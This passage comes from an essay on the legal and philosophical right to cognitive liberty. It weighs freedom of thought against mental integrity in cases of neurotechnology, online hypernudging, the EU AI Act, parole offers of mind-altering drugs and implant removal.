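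Crutchfield's criticism of Bublitz is fair on one point. Bublitz acknowledges that one person's freedom of thought can conflict with another's freedom to speak and says the two need balancing, but Crutchfield says Bublitz doesn't explain how to balance them.

### What the right is for

A clearer idea of why minds deserve protection might help settle what the right forbids. One of Douglas and Forsberg's three rationales appeals to intuitions about pairs of cases. In one pair, a barista thinks a regular customer looks a little down and slips a mild, short-acting antidepressant into his coffee, while another barista thinks her customer looks wheezy and slips in an asthma drug. Both interfere with the customer's body to about the same degree, but the first seems more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. A duty not to interfere with minds would explain why. Crutchfield replies that he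 doesn't share the intuition that people have such a right. Even those who do might attribute the difference to the risks of psychiatric drugs, although the drug in the example is mild, which is meant to rule this out.

The argument from consistency with bodily integrity does not depend on how anyone reacts to the baristas, so it is harder for Crutchfield to dismiss. The usual reasons for protecting the body, such as an interest in autonomy, apply at least as well to the mind.

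Technology is secondary to the argument. It helps rebut the objections that nobody can really invade a mind, that the law protecting bodies already covers the serious cases, and that mental changes are too hard to prove. The example of the housemate's magnets answers the second objection well. The first was always doubtful because, as Crutchfield says, minds have never been closed to outside influence.

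Douglas and Forsberg criticise Bublitz and Merkel for inferring too quickly that citizens have a right against governments rewriting their desires from the claim that governments obviously must not do so. Perhaps governments should refrain simply because rewriting desires would usually cause more harm than good. They also leave open which means of influence the right forbids.

In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas proposes that the right protects people against some actions that change their mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. For example, a spray that made buyers more trusting would work equally well for honest and dishonest sellers, whereas a buyer who trusted a seller because of his good record could stop trusting him on learning that the record was false. Douglas counts brain interventions without consent as the most obvious infringements.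 He also includes subliminal images and some forms of conditioning, such as loot boxes, which are randomised rewards in computer games. His test therefore covers the online store, which would be presumed innocent under Bublitz's distinction between direct and indirect interventions.

Ratoff's *The Right to Mental Autonomy* goes further and defines the right as one to form attitudes in light of reasons. Only influence that tries to engage people's rational faculties is fully permissible. This explains why an argument is acceptable and a drug is not, but it also makes advertisements that give no reasons objectionable, along with many nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any option. A cafeteria that puts salad at eye level would need an excuse. So, it seems, would someone who plays cheerful music to lift a friend's spirits. Crutchfield's objection is strongest against this version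 of the right. The definition may also be too narrow, because pain is not an attitude people form for reasons, and it is unclear how the account applies to the housemate with the magnets. Douglas avoids the first problem by claiming only that *some* nonrational influences infringe the right, but he then needs a further test to identify them.

### Influence that adapts to its target

Online targeting makes the choice between these tests more urgent. Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, argues for extending mental self-determination to cover such targeting. His main concern is the "hypernudge", a term from the legal scholar Karen Yeung. A cafeteria owner has to put the salad in one place for everybody, but software can change what each person sees, observe what she does, and change it again. Faraoni gives the example of a system that infers from a woman's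 posts that she is pregnant and how she feels about it, and that has data on how often a picture of a baby has led her to buy something.

Under Bublitz's distinction, this is indirect influence because the woman sees the picture. It is therefore presumptively permissible and may even count as free speech. Separating stimuli that people notice from those they don't would not change this result, since she notices the picture. But she can't see that the system chose it because it had worked on her before, so she has little chance to resist the method, even though she can reflect on the advertisement.

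Bublitz and Merkel's offence includes a ban on exploiting weaknesses, which fits this better than the distinction between routes does. The ban still needs a limit, because most advertising appeals to some weakness. In *Enslaving Minds*, Ligthart (2025) draws on the philosopher Allen Wood, who holds that an exploiter uses someone's vulnerability to gain control over her and then benefits from that control. On this account, a company that profits from compulsive spending would be an exploiter, but a cafeteria that wants its customers to eat vegetables would not. Exploitation can't be the only test, though, because the housemate with the magnets gains nothing. Whether targeting is severe enough to be a crime depends on how much it changes people's decisions, which experiments would have to measure.

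By 2025 Bublitz was judging interventions by several criteria. In the UOC interview he asked how aware people are of an intervention and how much control they have over it, whether it bypasses rational thinking, whether it respects them as self-controlled beings or exploits their weaknesses, and what it aims to do. He expected many grey areas, and remarked that the European Union had struggled to draw the line in its AI Act. For brain interventions he kept a simple rule, which was to ban those done without consent except in extraordinary circumstances. He thought severe interference might require new offences.

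The AI Act's prohibition depends on both the method used and its effect. Elizalde Carranza, in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, describes the prohibited methods as "subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques". According to IAPP's *Neurotechnologies under the EU AI Act*, the ban on subliminal techniques applies only if they materially distort a person's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

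The ban may also cover both of Bublitz's routes. Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions brain-machine interfaces as a possible means of subliminal influence, and *Brain stimulation may be a subliminal technique* (Bublitz, Kellmeyer and Molnár-Gábor, 2025) makes the same connection for brain stimulation. The same test would then apply to a hidden image and an electric current, much as Levy would want. However, the condition of significant harm makes the ban narrower than the right Bublitz defends. For example, an AI-controlled headset that secretly made its wearer more cheerful would infringe the right but might not breach the ban.

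## Whether one right can hold both sides

Suppose a man is serving an indefinite prison sentence for violent assaults, and a parole board offers to release him if he takes a drug that reduces impulsive aggression. Bublitz's right includes the freedom to alter one's own mind, which supports letting him accept. It also protects him from having others alter his mind, which requires that he consent freely, but he will stay in prison if he refuses. Both sides of the right apply to the same man and the same drug, so a court can't resolve the case by favouring one person over another.

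Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2023) discuss offers of this kind in *The various faces of vulnerability*. The interventions could include drugs that lower the libido of some sex offenders, antidepressants that might make violent offenders less impulsive, and weak electrical brain stimulation, which reduced offenders' self-reported aggression in one study.

### An offer of early release

If the man validly consents, the drug will not normally infringe his human rights. His consent is valid only if he is competent, properly informed and chooses voluntarily. The European Court of Human Rights has often doubted that people in custody can choose voluntarily. In *R.S. v. Hungary*, a driver was catheterised under police control so that the authorities could test him for alcohol or drugs, and the Court doubted that he had any real choice. In *Juhnke v. Turkey*, a detained woman resisted a gynaecological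 examination and then gave in to persuasion, and the Court could not be sure that her consent was free and informed.

Neither of them stood to gain anything comparable to early release. A closer precedent is a warning about surgical castration from the Committee for the Prevention of Torture, a European monitoring body. The Committee fears that prisoners and patients will "acquiesce rather than consent" if the alternative may be indefinite confinement. Some lawyers think courts should presume that prisoners cannot voluntarily agree to medical procedures that the prison authorities initiate.

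That presumption would protect the man from pressure by taking the choice away from him. Marc Blitz, Bublitz's co-editor, warns against too easily using a prisoner's vulnerability as an excuse to deny him technology he wants to use on his own mind. Imprisonment may strengthen his reasons for wanting it, since some studies suggest that a few months in prison weaken self-control. Weaker self-control could also make him a worse judge of the offer.

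The American law professor Hank Greely, whose proposals Sommaggio and colleagues discuss, would allow a choice between jail and a safe, effective brain intervention. He accepts that some offers are improper, such as a court letting a man choose between jail and voting for a particular party. Greely also wants a process to ensure that the offender is competent, has thought hard about the decision, and is not acting "in hope of early release". No offender could meet that last condition here, because the board is offering early release.

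A court would do better to ask what happens to the man if he refuses. If he would serve out his original sentence, the offer gives him an extra option. His wish to leave prison then doesn't invalidate his consent, just as a patient's wish to escape pain doesn't invalidate consent to surgery. But if the board would otherwise have released him by now, it is keeping him locked up to make him take the drug. An indefinite sentence makes these situations hard to tell apart because it has no fixed release date.

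The court would also need to know whether he could later stop taking the drug without returning to prison. Ligthart and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from the rules on medical research with prisoners, which let participants withdraw at any time.

If the court finds that his consent was not free, the outcome depends on which right it applies. Under the qualified right in Article 8 of the European Convention, crime prevention could still justify the treatment, although the state might need stronger reasons because the man is vulnerable. If the drug infringed his absolute freedom of thought, no reason could justify the treatment.

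### When other people enhance themselves

The two sides can also conflict when they belong to different people. A surgeon who refuses a stimulant may feel pressure to take it if most of her colleagues do. Bublitz thinks such pressure does not by itself justify a ban. Sommaggio and colleagues report a further worry that surgeons and pilots might acquire a professional duty to enhance themselves. For now, doubts about whether enhancers are safe and effective rule out such a duty. But if a safe drug clearly reduced surgical errors, an injured patient might argue that the surgeon was negligent not to take it.

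The surgeon has no complaint against a colleague who takes the stimulant, since he has done nothing to her mind. She has a much stronger complaint against a hospital that makes the drug a condition of her job, or a court that counts her refusal as negligence. The law could respect both sides of the right by stopping the hospital from requiring the drug while letting the colleague take it. If the drug saved many lives, the hospital might still be entitled to move her to less critical work.

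This solution does not help someone with no employer. A freelance translator is free to refuse an enhancement drug, but if she loses clients to competitors who take it, she may no longer be able to earn a living.

### Permissions and claims

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers use the word "right" for several things. A person has a claim if somebody else owes her a duty, and she has a privilege to do something if nobody has a claim that she refrain. The colleague has a privilege to take the stimulant. The surgeon has a claim that nobody slip it into her coffee, but she has no claim that her colleagues stay unenhanced.

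Hohfeld also identified powers to change legal relations and immunities against such changes. When the prisoner consents, he uses a power to release the doctor from a duty not to alter his mind. The freedom to alter one's own mind also needs an immunity, since a legislature could otherwise remove the privilege by passing a ban. Ownership of a house combines claims, privileges, powers and immunities, so a right over one's mind could too.

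The philosopher Stephen Rainey applies Hohfeld's scheme and argues that mental integrity and cognitive liberty are best understood as privileges, which impose no duties on others and provide no legal remedy. His reason is that people interfere with one another's thinking whenever they talk. If a friend thinks the number 9 bus goes to Shepherd's Bush when it goes to Aldwych, a duty not to interfere with her thoughts would forbid anyone to correct her. Such a duty would also let students take legal action against a logic teacher who marked their inferences wrong. Rainey thinks that norms of reasoning should govern these exchanges. He also thinks that the law of assault and coercion already deals with serious abuses, and that data protection law should cover recordings of brain activity.

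Rainey's examples show that a claim against mental interference can't be unlimited, but it doesn't need to be. People have a claim against being punched even though they jostle each other on trains. Existing law also doesn't obviously cover every serious case. For example, the housemate who eases a sleeping man's pain with magnets never touches him, coerces him or records his brain activity.

Bublitz later described both sides as claims. *Critical Reflections on the Need for a Right to Mental Self-Determination* (2020) quotes his definition of the right as claims against interfering with minds, either by altering them or "by imposing legal duties pertaining to them". A stranger who spikes a drink interferes in the first way, and a government that bans a psychedelic interferes in the second. The definition covers both sides, but it doesn't follow that both claims deserve the same strength.

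### How strong the right should be

If the right protects both sides equally, it either rules out every drug ban or is weak enough that the state could argue for treating the prisoner by force.

The second danger is real. Ienca and Andorno note that some philosophers want safe and effective moral enhancement to be compulsory, and others would require it for persistent violent offenders. They take no position, but accept that a right to mental integrity might have such exceptions. Greely asks why a state may imprison a man in a failing attempt to change his behaviour but may not use a brain treatment that works. Sommaggio and colleagues answer that a prisoner can resist ordinary attempts to reform him, and an effective brain intervention would take that ability away. This is a good reason to protect people more strongly against such interventions than against imprisonment, but it does not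 show that the protection must be absolute.

The two sides don't have to be equally strong. Blitz compares sovereignty over the mind with sovereignty over the body, which includes both the freedom to refuse surgery and the freedom to have it. A competent adult may refuse almost any operation, but the state may ban a dangerous procedure and decide who is qualified to perform a safe one. The legal scholar Nita Farahany similarly treats cognitive liberty as a bundle of rights that courts should balance against society's interests, except for freedom of thought, which stays absolute. A judge would then have to decide which right in the bundle a case involved, and the parties would have good reason to dispute that decision.

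### New rights or an old one

Ienca and Andorno avoid the conflict by adopting only the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. They add three rights:

- Mental privacy protects brain data and the brain activity that produces them.
- Mental integrity protects people from unauthorised manipulation of their neural signals that harms them.
- Psychological continuity protects people's identity and habitual preferences from changes they did not agree to, even harmless ones.

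Ienca and Andorno's scheme covers some cases that a right against coercion would miss. Someone who hacked an implant and secretly made its owner more cheerful would violate her psychological continuity without coercing or obviously harming her. The scheme is less useful in the prisoner's case, because it explains why the board needs his consent but not why he should be allowed to give it. This gap is odd, because Ienca and Andorno also describe the positive side of cognitive liberty as a prerequisite of the other three rights.

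Sommaggio and colleagues want a new declaration of human neuro-rights, modelled on the international declaration on the human genome. They find Bublitz's position hard to determine. By their account, he moved from a right to mental self-determination to freedom of thought, and then to a broader "freedom of mind" in an article on moral enhancement. They would protect people's freedom from interventions by others and their freedom to alter their own minds. But they write that they do not mind what form the new rights take, so whoever drafted the declaration would have to decide how strong those rights should be.

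Bublitz changed his approach in a 2015 handbook chapter, where he presented cognitive liberty as the existing human right to freedom of thought. The advantage is that states have already accepted that right and the law already treats it as absolute. He admitted that the right had "failed to stand the test of practical applicability", which Sommaggio and colleagues count against him. The criticism is fair, but a new right would have no case law either.

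In the Cambridge handbook that also contains *Critical Reflections*, Bublitz still argued that gaps in existing protection called for a self-standing right to mental self-determination. By 2024 he was "restating and reaffirming" existing protection, to quote an article title reproduced in *Neurotech* (2025). In his 2025 interview with UOC he called neurorights "misguided". He objected that they imply existing rights are inadequate, and that new rights might protect people less.

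Recast in this way, the right may not cover the freedom to alter one's own mind. In *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022) list three protections: nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts, punish them for their thoughts, or impermissibly alter their thoughts. They add that states may have to foster an environment in which people can think freely. They do not list a right to take mind-altering drugs. Some scholars derive such a right from freedom of thought, but the qualified right to self-determination under Article 8 is an easier basis for it.

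International bodies have not settled the matter. Bublitz says the UN is right to interpret existing rights instead of creating new ones, and Ahmed Shaheed's 2021 report as special rapporteur supports him by treating freedom of thought as both broad and absolute. According to Zhao and Lin's *Consent in flux* (2026), the recommendation on neurotechnology that UNESCO adopted in November 2025 contains principles to safeguard mental integrity and cognitive liberty, so it keeps the term Bublitz had tried to absorb into freedom of thought. Andorno's *Analysis of the existing European human rights framework*, a report for a Council of Europe committee, puts cognitive liberty and freedom of thought under a single heading. According to GESDA's *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind*, the UN Human Rights Council has asked states about the risks of using neurotechnology in the administration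 of justice and the safeguards it would need. Those safeguards would have to cover cases like the parole board's offer.

### What counts as a thought

If freedom of thought is absolute, it matters a great deal what counts as a thought. Bublitz reads the word broadly. Ligthart (2025) argues against him for a moderate reading in *What is thought, or what should it be?*. On this reading, the right mainly covers thoughts that have a major impact on how a person lives, such as political, philosophical and scientific views. It would probably not cover a preference for tea over coffee.

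Part of the evidence is that the drafters of the Universal Declaration added "thought" to "religion" and "conscience" in order to protect views of this kind. Bublitz answers that nothing shows they meant to protect only these views, and Ligthart largely concedes this.

The case law is harder for Bublitz to dismiss. The European Court has repeatedly held that Article 9 of the Convention, which guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion, covers only views with a certain "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Bublitz replies that these cases concern how people act on their beliefs, where courts have to be strict because a protected belief can excuse someone from a general duty such as military service. An unexpressed thought rarely affects anyone else. Ligthart points out that Article 9 protects the outward manifestation of religion and belief but not of thought, so when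 the Court applies its formula to freedom of thought, it must mean inner thought. Ligthart's is the better reading of the Court's words, though Bublitz has a good argument that the Court should change them.

On a narrow reading, most uses of neurotools fall outside the absolute right. The prisoner's aggressive impulses are not a serious and coherent view, so he would have to rely on his qualified right to mental integrity, and the state could argue that crime prevention justified treating him. The freedom to alter one's own mind would also lose protection, because someone who takes a psychedelic or asks for a happier mood is seldom trying to form a political opinion.

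A broad reading would protect the prisoner's refusal much better. It would also create problems for other legal rules, such as compulsory schooling, the duty of witnesses to say what they remember and, if it covered drug use, every drug ban.

Bublitz therefore proposes a second filter, under which only serious interferences would infringe the right. Courts would judge seriousness by the importance of the thought, the nature of the interference and the intrusiveness of the means. Ligthart welcomes this idea and compares it to the absolute ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, which applies only above a minimum level of severity. To decide whether treatment is severe enough, the European Court considers its physical and mental effects, how the authorities carried it out, the victim's age and health, and the surrounding circumstances.

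The filter works only if judges consider how grave the interference is and ignore how useful it might be. If a judge could find forced medication less serious because it prevented crime, the right would in effect be qualified. Properly applied, the filter would give each side of cognitive liberty a suitable strength by placing the two sides under different rights. Drugging a man against his will is highly intrusive and could infringe an absolute right. A ban on a drug does not act on his brain, so it would probably fall below the threshold, and he would have to challenge it under the qualified right to private life.

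### A firm ban and a possible moratorium

Bublitz's policy advice in the UOC interview is uneven in the same way. He wants "clear and non-negotiable red lines" against altering or revealing thought without consent, even if they make police work more difficult. He recommends strict regulation of consumer neurotechnology and perhaps a moratorium on non-medical brain implants.

Bublitz also allows exceptions in extraordinary circumstances, which makes the red line less firm. He may mean that interventions affecting thought are always forbidden and other interventions in the mind are occasionally allowed. In that case, the scope of the ban again depends on what counts as a thought. Otherwise, he has accepted the sort of exception that Boire left undefined in 2004.

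Bublitz continues to defend the absolute reading. The Nathanson Centre's *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human* reports on his lecture titled "Defending the Absolute Nature of Freedom of Thought". In a July 2026 keynote, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation's *Freedom of thought in the age of neurotechnology* (2026), he argued that freedom of thought matters partly because a functioning democracy requires it. That reason applies much more clearly to political thinking than to a patient's mood or a prisoner's temper.

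The moratorium is harder to reconcile with the freedom to alter and with Bublitz's earlier presumption of liberty, because it would stop even a well-informed adult who accepted the risks. It could be justified for a time, since brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection, and nobody knows how healthy people would fare with an implant over decades. But this justification weakens as implants become safer. Bublitz's distrust of the companies that sell neurotechnology is a reason to regulate them, but it doesn't show that their customers should have no implants.

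A moratorium would also have to distinguish medical from non-medical use. In March 2026 China approved the first invasive brain-computer interface for routine clinical use, and a moratorium would clearly not affect it, because it is for people with paralysis. The request of the German patient who wanted to be a little happier is harder to classify. His electrodes treated a disorder but the extra voltage would not have, so an official would have to decide how much happiness counts as health.

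Implants can also make the two sides of the right impossible to separate. Zhao and Lin describe Patient R, whose implant predicted her epileptic seizures. She lost it against her will and said afterwards that she had lost a part of herself. People who join implant trials may sign forms agreeing to have the device removed when the study ends. Zhao and Lin argue that this early consent should not conclusively authorise the removal, because nobody can know beforehand what it is like to live with the device and depend on it. A patient who asks to keep her implant is both exercising her freedom to alter her mind and refusing to let others change it back. If the law protected these under separate rights of different strengths, she would have to divide a single request between them, and the outcome might depend on which half the judge considered first.
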